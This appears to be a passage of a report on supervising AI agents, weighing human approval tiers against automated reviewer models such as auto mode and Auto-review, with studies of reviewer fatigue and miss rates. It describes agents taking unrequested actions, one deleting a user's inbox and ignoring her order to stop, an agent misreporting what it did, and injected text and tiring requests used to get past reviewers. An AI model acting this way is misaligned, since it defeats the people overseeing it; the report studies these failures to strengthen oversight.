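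A delay has a similar effect for actions that nobody wants to confirm one by one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a middle tier in which the user sees a notification and has a short time to cancel, such as 30 seconds. That could work for one person with one assistant. In the shop, with 1,000 replies spread over an eight-hour day, a new notification would appear about every 29 seconds, so a clerk would have to watch the screen all day.

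Longer delays suit refunds better. The shop's program could hold the day's refunds until the next morning so that a clerk could review them and remove any that looked wrong. The delay would also leave time for new information, such as a carrier's scan showing that a "missing" parcel had arrived. Honest customers would wait a day longer for their money. Replies about a parcel due this afternoon can't be held that long.

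Snapshots are useful for changes to the shop's own records. Before the agent changes an address, the program saves the old one. Waghmare and Sufi require confirmation that the copy exists before the action goes ahead under the lower class. If the copy fails, the action returns to its original class. Before restoring a record, the program should also check that nobody has changed it since the agent did, so that it doesn't erase a clerk's later correction. Bahidika also recommends soft deletion, in which the system hides a record and keeps it for a while before removing it.

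None of these methods can undo a disclosure. A draft or a delay gives the shop a chance to stop a message before it leaves, but restoring a snapshot of the customer database doesn't help once a stranger has read the data. Restoring a snapshot also doesn't reverse the effects a change has had outside the database. For example, once the carrier has printed a label, restoring the old address in the shop's database doesn't redirect the parcel.

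### The shop's four tiers

The shop can sort its replies by whether they use a template. For common questions, the agent picks a template and the program fills in the order details, so the agent can't add a promise. The agent can send these replies without approval, but a clerk reads anything it writes freely before it goes out. Suppose 80% of the 1,000 daily replies fitted a template. At a minute each, the clerk could check the other 200 in about three hours and 20 minutes, while checking all 1,000 would take almost 17 hours. Reporting the templated replies to the clerk can't undo a mistake, but it lets the clerk send a correction and fix a faulty template before hundreds more go out.

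Invoices and return labels can follow the same rule. Sending one is irreversible, but the file tool's limits already restrict which document can be sent and who can receive it. Someone who had broken into the customer's mailbox would probably find the same name and address in the order confirmation.

The value of the order determines when a clerk checks an address change. For cheaper orders, the program makes the change and saves the old address, and a clerk reads the list of changes before the parcels leave. A thief could gain more from an expensive order, so a clerk approves the change before the program makes it.

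The tier for small refunds is provisional. The cap limits each loss to €50, but the shop doesn't yet know how often the agent would pay the wrong person, and overpaid customers are unlikely to report it. For now, a clerk approves every refund, and the shop can revise the tier once it has calculated what that approval is worth. If no clerk responds, the refund stays pending, in line with AWS's advice to fall back on a safe default.

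The amounts in the table are assumptions.

| Action | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the matched customer's order | Act freely | It changes nothing, and the token opens no other customer's orders |
| Read a customer's email | Act freely | No links or outside images load |
| Send a templated reply to the matched customer | Act and report | It is irreversible, but the program controls the contents |
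| Send any other reply to the matched customer | Approve first | It could contain a false statement or an unwanted promise |
| Send the matched order's invoice or return label | Act and report | It is irreversible, but it reveals little that is new to the mailbox |
| Change the address before shipping, on an order up to €100 | Act and report | A clerk can restore the old address until the parcel leaves |
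| Change the address before shipping, on a larger order | Approve first | A diverted parcel would cost more |
| Refund up to €50 | Approve first (provisional) | The shop doesn't yet know the error rate |
| Refund more than €50 | Reserved for a person | The agent's refund tool can't pay this much |
| Answer a sender whom the shop can't match to a customer | Reserved for a person | A clerk has to find out who is writing |
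| Change the refund policy, the limits or the tiers | Reserved for a person | The agent could otherwise remove its own restrictions |

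## What human reviewers catch and how to set up their review

The "approve first" tier protects the shop only if the clerk notices when a proposed action is wrong. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) warns that an agent has more autonomy than its settings suggest when approvals are a formality. A clerk who approved every refund would in effect move refunds into the "act freely" tier. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often people notice bad requests, with mostly discouraging results.

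### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in which they had to approve or refuse an agent's commands in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Approving the command did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed.

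Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's automated reviewer stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic reports the table's counts of commands caught only by testers and only by the automated reviewer, and the other two counts follow from the totals.

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

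The testers therefore added very little to the automated reviewer. But Willison points out that the automated reviewer would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, though testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

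Anthropic sells Claude Code and used the study to justify the new default, so it had an interest in this result. The testers worked in disposable environments rather than on their own systems, so a dangerous command couldn't harm anyone's work. A clerk who might have to explain a missing payment would probably read more carefully. On the other hand, the commands in the study were clearly dangerous, and a bad refund request is harder to spot because it usually looks like a good one. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused harmless commands, which matters because a tester who refused everything would have scored 100%.

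The sample is large enough that chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. But the figure may not apply to people other than the testers, so the shop shouldn't use it as a forecast for its clerk. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because testers had as little at stake at the beginning as at the end. The flagged sessions from real use point in the same direction, with more serious unintended harm under manual approval, although users who choose different settings may also do different work.

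### What approval rates show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and it suspects that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that. If 10 of every 1,000 requests were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%, and a reviewer who never read anything would approve 100%.

When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, so they evidently read the plans. Many of those rejections probably mean that the user preferred another approach, and the 39% therefore doesn't measure how often users catch harm.

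Users also switch the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those, the user had allowed actions to run without a prompt. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often unreviewed actions cause damage.

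One reason for people's impatience is that very few agent actions appear irreversible. In Anthropic's February study of agent use, more than 99% of the decisions made by someone who approved every call would have been about actions that could probably be undone. The study also found that a person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may also come more often from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom.

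### Automation bias and fading attention

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge, a human factors researcher who studied how people work with machines, described the underlying problem as one of the "ironies of automation". According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), she argued that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, while their skill at it declines. If the shop's agent writes most of the replies, the clerk gets less practice with carriers and returns, and then has to recognise a wrong answer about a customs charge without having handled one for months.

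Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it can lead people to overlook a problem that the system didn't flag or to act on the system's wrong advice. In the shop, a clerk might miss a forged photograph because the agent didn't flag it, or approve an unjustified refund because the agent recommended it.

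In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies of automated support in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they explained both complacency and automation bias by how people divide their attention. People with several things to do give less attention to whatever seems to be going well. A reliable agent seems to be working well almost all the time, so a clerk who reviews its work while also answering the telephone will tend to neglect its requests. Watching for rare events is also tiring, and people usually notice fewer of them as time passes (vigilance loss). Telling the clerk to be careful changes none of this, and improving the agent makes its errors rarer and easier to miss.

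The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Labelling data is far simpler than supervising an agent, but the result applies directly to approval screens, where approving often takes one click and refusing requires an explanation.

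### Experiments with people supervising agents

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who didn't work in software and so were more like the shop's clerk than Anthropic's programmers were. Each spent a few minutes supervising a simulated assistant through a day's worth of email, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve every action, a second saw only the ones a model passed on, and a third wrote standing rules beforehand ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action.

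| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Average requests per person |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| Decided what a model passed on | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Wrote standing rules | about 40% | 10.9 |

The model had sent all seven unrequested actions to people for approval, so every failure in the second group came from a person approving one. Participants in the third group mostly chose "ask", then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when asked, so deferring the decision didn't make them stricter.

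People were better at refusing some unrequested actions than others. In the group that had to approve every action, 30 of 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Overeager actions are typically extra steps that look helpful, so the shop's clerk would probably stop a file addressed to a stranger but might approve a reply that offers an upset customer an unauthorised discount. Some of the approvals weren't really mistakes, since Yan counted any action outside the assigned task as unrequested, and a participant may have been glad of the call.

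These participants stopped far more than the 13.6% stopped in Anthropic's study. They saw plain descriptions instead of commands, and the session was too short for much fatigue. Also, more than a third of the actions were bad, a much higher share than a clerk would see. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these factors mattered most.

People can also check the wrong things. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code with a hidden defect and sometimes code that visibly failed. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining confident, because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal the defect or misread the evidence of it. Obvious signs of trouble make people look closer, but harmful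 actions by an agent often come without them, as when a misdirected refund goes through as smoothly as a correct one.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (*Habituation at the Gate*, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Over the same months, approval of code written by people declined in the same projects.

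Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, since the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. But reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is better, and the agents' developers updated them during the period. The study did not measure code quality, so it can't distinguish a careless reviewer from one who has correctly learned that the agent improved. The shop will have the same problem if its clerk starts refusing fewer refunds.

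### Fewer requests and whole cases

The simplest response to fading attention is to ask for approval less often. With the tiers above, the clerk would each day review about 200 freely written replies, up to 20 small refunds and a few address changes. At a minute each, the clerk would reach the fiftieth request within the first hour. The shop could reduce this number by writing more templates and split the remaining requests between clerks working short shifts.

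The evidence that fewer requests help reviewers is indirect. Testers in Anthropic's study got worse as prompts accumulated, but participants in Yan's experiment who saw 10 requests did no better than those who saw 18. Cutting a short list may achieve little. Cutting 220 requests to 60 might help a lot, but no experiment described here tested that. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends moving people between tasks, including some work done without the agent. Working without the agent would keep the clerk in practice at writing replies, but these studies tested neither proposal.

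An "always allow" button is a bad way to reduce approval requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, surveyed another 115, and concluded that permission systems shouldn't treat repeated approvals, which may reflect fatigue, as a stable preference. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* allows standing permissions only if each covers a specific command or resource and can be revoked. In the shop, a clerk who has approved 100 refunds in a row should not be able to move refunds into a lower tier from the approval screen.

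Reviewing a whole plan instead of single steps has somewhat better support. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four forms of oversight with 48 people on live websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but people using these strategies weren't correspondingly better at stopping a problematic action once it was visible. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that confirming at selected points took less time than confirming only at the end, and 39 of 48 participants preferred it. The time saved came mainly from catching early mistakes before the agent built on them.

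A plan can also reassure people too easily. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that participants who accepted a wrong answer often did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. They compared three displays, and participants found the fewest errors when shown a flowchart of the process. They also cite *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment with an older model, as evidence that involving users in planning doesn't lead them to trust the agent the right amount.

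For the shop, a plan is one customer's case. The clerk could see a €40 refund together with the email announcing it, and approve or refuse both at once. The clerk then gets fewer requests and can spot contradictions, such as an email that promises €60. After approval, the program must run exactly the tool calls the clerk saw. If the agent changes the amount or adds a step, the approval no longer applies.

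### What the clerk needs to see

Approval prompts often show an instruction but not its effect. In 31 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, users had approved something whose consequences the prompt didn't reveal. One prompt asked permission to run a setup script, which looks routine, but the script could contain any code. In the shop, an equivalent prompt would be "Send file 20817 to customer 5533". To judge that request, the clerk needs to see the customer's name and email address, and the document itself.

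The program should take these details from the tool call and the shop's records, because the agent's own description may be wrong. In a test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two. Planted text could also make the agent write a misleading summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) relays a warning from Google DeepMind about attacks that show reviewers harmless-looking summaries or wear them out with requests.

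Clearer information alone doesn't ensure that reviewers catch errors. Yan's participants saw the data, recipient or amount for every action in plain language, but those asked to approve each action still let through about 40% of the unrequested ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly changed, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the test could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, but the rise in confidence is still a reason to test any new approval screen before relying on it.

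The hidden defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues are a reason to show reviewers evidence that could prove a request wrong. If a customer reports a missing parcel, for example, the carrier's last scan is more useful than the agent's reasons for granting the refund. The table shows how the shop might arrange this, using assumed waiting times.

| Request | Exact action shown | Evidence shown beside it | If nobody answers |
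|---|---|---|---|
| Refund up to €50 | Amount, order and payment method | Carrier's last scan, earlier refunds, recent address changes | No refund; a second clerk receives the request after four hours |
| Reply without a template | Recipient and full text | Customer's email in plain text, relevant policy | No reply; a second clerk receives it after two hours |
| Address change on an order above €100 | Old and new addresses | Order value, shipping time, other recent changes to the account | The warehouse holds the parcel |

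### Time, authority and unanswered requests

A reviewer is useful only if they can refuse an action. Dan Leiva, an AI consultant quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, argues that companies should name the person responsible and let that person stop an action without being penalised. This is a practitioner's opinion, but a sensible one. If the shop measured its clerk by cases closed per hour, for example, each careful refusal would lower the clerk's score.

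The experiment with 2,784 people supports a narrower rule, that refusing should take no more effort than approving. The clerk should be able to refuse with one click and add a reason later. Salerno and colleagues also recommend distinguishing between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. Otherwise the agent may respond to a refused €50 refund by proposing €45.

AWS recommends a time limit for each approval request. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or a safe fallback applies, usually blocking the action. An action that goes ahead without an answer hasn't been reviewed, so this recommendation doesn't need an experiment to justify it. But blocking the tool call isn't always safe. Suppose a customer has moved house and the agent asks for approval to change the delivery address. If nobody answers before three o'clock and the change is blocked, the parcel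 leaves for the old address. Holding the parcel delays it by a day, but the reviewer can still choose either address.

### Planted test cases

The shop can find out what its clerks catch by planting faulty requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* describes a test in which reviewers receive proposals with a material error, and the system blocks the action even if they approve it. The test measures the detection rate, the share of harmful proposed actions that a reviewer stops. Anthropic's study used the same method, so it is practical. Neither source shows that planted tests make reviewers more attentive, although they might.

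A test case should resemble the errors the shop fears, such as a refund for a parcel the carrier has scanned as delivered, or a reply promising free returns for life. It has to appear on the normal screen among real requests. Suppose the shop plants two a day for 30 working days and the clerks stop 45 of the 60. The measured detection rate is 75%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 63% to 84%. The result covers only the kinds of error the shop planted. It may also overstate the share of errors clerks normally catch, because frequent tests make bad requests more common than usual.

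The shop should also count the harmless requests that clerks refuse. Their share of all harmless requests is the false-block rate, and it will rise if clerks who fear the tests start refusing anything unusual. Telling clerks about the tests, and using the results to improve the screen instead of to discipline people, should reduce that fear.

Ordinary records are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Yu and colleagues suggest a second look at long runs of approvals. A run of 100 approvals could mean that all 100 refunds deserved approval, so the shop should use such signs to decide when to run more tests.

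### Watching and interrupting instead

The evidence on fatigue supports Anthropic's argument for having people watch agents and interrupt them instead of approving every action. A person who makes a few real decisions may prevent more harm than one who clicks through hundreds of prompts. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

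People can also oversee an agent in ways other than approving its actions or watching it work. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they also set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent and reviewed finished work. The shop's caps and fixed recipients are limits set in advance, and they already cover some of what a clerk would otherwise have to check before approving.

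Interruptions are poor evidence that people catch harm, though. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The common reasons Anthropic lists don't include stopping a dangerous action. New users also had less need to interrupt, because Claude Code's default settings made them approve each action. The higher interruption rate among experienced users shows that they were paying some attention, but not how many harmful actions they would have stopped.

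Chen and colleagues found that whether a person watching an agent intervened depended partly on whether they could recognise that a risky moment needed judgment. The *Singapore Consensus* describes how OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, combined several safeguards for this reason. Operator asked for confirmation before actions with real consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declined some high-risk tasks.

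The agent also has to stop when told to. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists agents continuing after someone tries to interrupt them as one way oversight fails. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. The shop's stop button should therefore make the program that forwards tool calls stop forwarding them, so that nothing further goes out even if the agent keeps making requests.

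A clerk can watch the shop's lower-stakes address changes rather than approve each one, because the clerk can still reverse them before the parcel leaves. The same could work for refunds held overnight, since the clerk could review 20 together and notice that four were going to the same street. Freely written replies can't wait that long, so the shop still needs a clerk to approve them, or another reviewer that doesn't tire.

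## Letting a second model review the actions

The shop could also have a second model review the agent's actions. This reviewer would work at the same point as the clerk, after the agent requests a tool call and before the program carries it out. The two best-documented examples are auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex, both of which are used for programming. Both companies have published error rates, but outside researchers measured a far higher rate for auto mode than the one Anthropic published.

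### Which actions reach the reviewer

Most actions never do. Anthropic's *permission modes*, the current documentation for Claude Code, describes a fixed order for handling each action, with a few exceptions:

1. The user's own rules apply first. They can allow an action, refuse it or require a person's approval. Auto mode suspends any "allow" rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, since the most dangerous commands would otherwise bypass the reviewer.
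2. Reading files and editing them in the working folder go ahead without review, except in protected places such as the agent's own settings.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including most shell commands, web requests and outside tools.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the Codex agent works inside its sandbox without review. When it needs to go outside the sandbox, for instance to reach a blocked website, it asks for approval, and the request goes to a reviewer model instead of a person. This arrangement gives the agent no new permissions.

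In both designs the deployer has to be right about which actions are harmless, because the reviewer can't stop an action that skips it.

### What the reviewer knows

The two companies give their reviewers different evidence. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes the results of tool calls because planted text would arrive there. When Anthropic tested including the explanations and results, the reviewer got worse at catching overeager actions. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the reviewer then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

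A drawback of this design is that if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the reviewer can't check whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. Anthropic has since given the reviewer selected facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

OpenAI's reviewer also receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer in Cursor, another programming tool, can open files. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that a command to run a script can be safe or dangerous depending on what the script contains. The extra evidence makes an action's effect easier to judge, but planted text can reach the reviewer through it.

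*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which reading the command was not enough to spot the harm. A deployment tool also overwrote a source file, and a database update also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed both commands, which were exactly what the user had requested. The paper's system first runs a command in a sandbox and gives the approver a short report of the effects. With that report, the approver blocked both. Two selected cases can't show how often this works, but the shop could use the same idea. Its program could show the reviewer that a €40 refund would be the customer's third this month.

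The shop can't simply give its reviewer the same kinds of evidence that auto mode uses, because a customer doesn't have a programmer's authority to approve actions. If the shop passed a customer's email to the reviewer as the user's message, any text planted in it would count as permission. The reviewer should use the refund policy to decide what is allowed and the order record to establish the facts. It does need the email, labelled as untrusted, to judge whether a reply answers the customer's question. For a refund, a fixed category such as "missing parcel" may be enough in place of the email.

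### Two stages and their errors

Auto mode's reviewer first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. Any action it doesn't flag goes ahead. If it does flag the action, it considers the same evidence again, this time reasoning step by step, and that second answer is final. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
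| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 ordinary tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first one flagged, so it can reduce false blocks but cannot catch harmful actions that the first one missed. Among the 10,000 ordinary calls, it cut false blocks from about 850 to about 40. Among the 1,000 leaks, it let through 39 that the first stage would have stopped. Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful actions are. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were overeager, it would spare the user about 800 false blocks and release roughly one more harmful action.

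The 17% is the most relevant of these figures for ordinary use because the cases were real, but it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Under the current documentation, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and an approval normally covers only one action. Some sharing of data outside the user's environment stays blocked even if the user asks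 for it.

### After a block

Both products let the agent continue after a block, giving it a reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the refusal. A false block therefore usually means just one more attempt, but a harmful action also gets more than one chance to pass. If each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the figure shows why both companies limit the number of refusals.

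Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row or ten among the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve one exact action for one retry, which the reviewer still checks.

In March, Claude Code ended a run if it reached the limit with no person present. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't happen. Ending the run would suit the shop better, because an agent that has proposed three unacceptable refunds for one email should hand the case to a clerk. The shop should also decide what happens if the reviewer fails to answer. When Anthropic's servers perform the review and return no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action.

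### OpenAI's figures

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In its illustration from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way in four of those cases, so only three interrupted the user, compared with 720 under manual approval.

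The reduction in interruptions measures convenience, since a reviewer that approved everything would have eliminated them. The approval rate of about 99% is also weak evidence of accuracy, because OpenAI measured it on requests that users had approved, and users approve nearly everything.

Detection rates are more informative. The reviewer stopped 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included injections that deleted or altered data, the rate for injections fell to 90.2%. They say most of the additional misses weren't serious enough to block, and that their researchers often agreed. That may be right, but the higher figure still depends on which attacks are counted. The reviewer scored 96.1% on another benchmark, which counted a run as caught if the reviewer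 would have refused any action in it.

OpenAI also found in its own attack tests that its reviewer could be misled into approving commands. The company doesn't present Auto-review as protection against a model that hides its aims, since such a model could write a harmless-looking request or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### The 81% miss rate

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) reports the highest published miss rate, from an independent test of auto mode in April. Ji, Li and colleagues wrote 128 requests for routine technical work, such as cancelling old computing jobs or restarting a faulty service. The user's aim was always clear, but the wording could leave the exact targets open, and there were forbidden targets with names similar to the permitted ones. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these affected a target it should have left alone. Auto mode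 allowed 115 of those 142, or 81.0%.

Part of the explanation is that 93 of the 253 actions were file edits, which skip the reviewer. In the test, the list of running jobs was a file in the project folder, and when the agent couldn't find the program for cancelling jobs, it often edited that file instead. Anthropic lets such edits through because programmers can inspect and reverse them later, but that reasoning fails if the file is the live record. The reviewer missed 64 of the 91 harmful actions that reached it (70.3%) and blocked 22 of the 69 harmless ones (31.9%).

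The shop could make the same mistake with address changes. If it exempted every edit to its own database from review, it would exempt these too, even though the carrier delivers to the changed address.

Ji and colleagues tested one model, once per request, in an artificial environment that lacked some of the usual programs. Another model judged the actions, though a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 44. These limits make the exact percentage uncertain, but they are very unlikely to explain the difference between 70% and 17%.

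The published miss rates cover almost the whole range from zero to 100%:

| Reviewer and test cases | Harmful cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review, synthetic prompt injections, three kinds of attack | Not given | 0.7% |
| Auto mode, synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Auto-review, synthetic overeager actions | Not given | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, commands from the study of paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
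| Auto mode, real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests, reviewed actions only | 91 | 70.3% |
| Auto mode, ambiguous requests, all actions | 142 | 81.0% |

The choice of test cases probably explains most of the spread. A reviewer can tell from the command alone that it uploads passwords to an unknown server. But whether it is wrong to cancel one of two similarly named jobs depends on who owns it, and auto mode's reviewer doesn't receive the query results that would show this. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their result with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately built cases on the edge of what the user had authorised.

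Results also depend on the reviewer's version. The March tests used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the current default is Sonnet 5, which is given more facts about the project. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and Anthropic then made changes that reduced the miss rate on those attacks from 12% to 7%. Nobody has shown how much the changes would help with ambiguous requests.

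The ambiguous cases are closest to the shop's situation because its software already prevents a reply from going to a stranger. The remaining errors are mostly plausible ones, such as refunding the wrong one of a customer's two orders. A reviewer that catches 99% of blatant attacks could still miss many of these.

### The comparison of real sessions

Tests can't show whether people or automated reviewers prevent more harm in daily work. The closest evidence is Anthropic's comparison of flagged Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. According to Anthropic's August announcement, auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

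Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not an experiment. Someone who handles a production database might keep manual approval because mistakes there are serious. Auto mode sessions may also have run longer. That would have given the agent more chances to cause harm, which would make the lower figure more impressive.

A bigger problem is that the percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 63 sessions with serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The systems could plausibly flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, since a blocked attempt may look suspicious without having done any damage. Anthropic doesn't give the number of flagged sessions in either mode, so readers can't rule this out.

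A model also graded how harmful each action was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Auto mode's reviewer most often got the second judgement wrong in March. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would have recorded some unauthorised actions as requested, most often those the reviewer had let through. People could estimate the size of this error by checking a random sample of the grades.

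The comparison and the study of paid testers together make it likely that auto mode is no worse than the approval typical Claude Code users actually give. The comparison doesn't establish that auto mode prevents more than half the harm, although the raw percentages might suggest that it does.

### For and against replacing people

The main argument for replacing human approval with a model's review is that many users approve prompts by habit or switch them off, so a reviewer that misses 17% of overeager actions may still be an improvement. In the tester study, auto mode's block rate also stayed flat however long the session lasted. Willison quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic, who claimed that the risks of prompt injection and data leaks were far lower with auto mode than with an average human reviewer.

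However, the average human reviewer is a low standard. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. A clerk may also have information that the reviewing model is never given, such as that the carrier's scanner was broken all morning.

Another objection is that if the agent and the reviewer are similar models, the misunderstanding that leads one to propose a bad action could lead the other to approve it. Using a model from another company might help, but none of the published tests measures how much. The problem is worse because a model may make the same mistake every time a particular wording appears, whereas a tired clerk's mistakes are scattered.

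Adding a human reviewer doesn't necessarily catch what the model misses. In the tester study, people refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed. The commands that were hard for the model were apparently hard for people too, so a deployer can't multiply the two miss rates to estimate the share of commands that both would miss.

Deployers can use different reviewers for different actions. In Claude Code, a user can require personal approval for particular commands while auto mode handles the rest. The shop could likewise still require a clerk to approve address changes on expensive orders, regardless of the automated reviewer's decision.

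### How the default changed

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced auto mode as a research preview that customers on the Team plan had to switch on. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while companies on Enterprise plans and developers using Anthropic's programming interface still had to switch it on. On 22 October Anthropic said that most of its other Claude apps would follow a week later on the same three plans.

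By November the default covered every plan. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, checked the product's documentation on 12 November and dates the change to version 2.1.283. The default applies to sessions a person starts in a terminal or in the VS Code editor. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, still start with manual approval.

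Claude Code also starts in manual mode when other software launches it, which is how support agents usually run. In these runs, it refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged the approval beforehand. A shop that built its support agent on Claude Code would therefore have to turn on the automated reviewer, and a shop that built its own tools would also have to supply the reviewer.

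The spread of auto mode as a default shows that Anthropic has confidence in it and that users dislike approval prompts, but it is not independent evidence that auto mode is safe. It also concerns only programming, where much of the work can be reversed.

### Testing a reviewer for the shop

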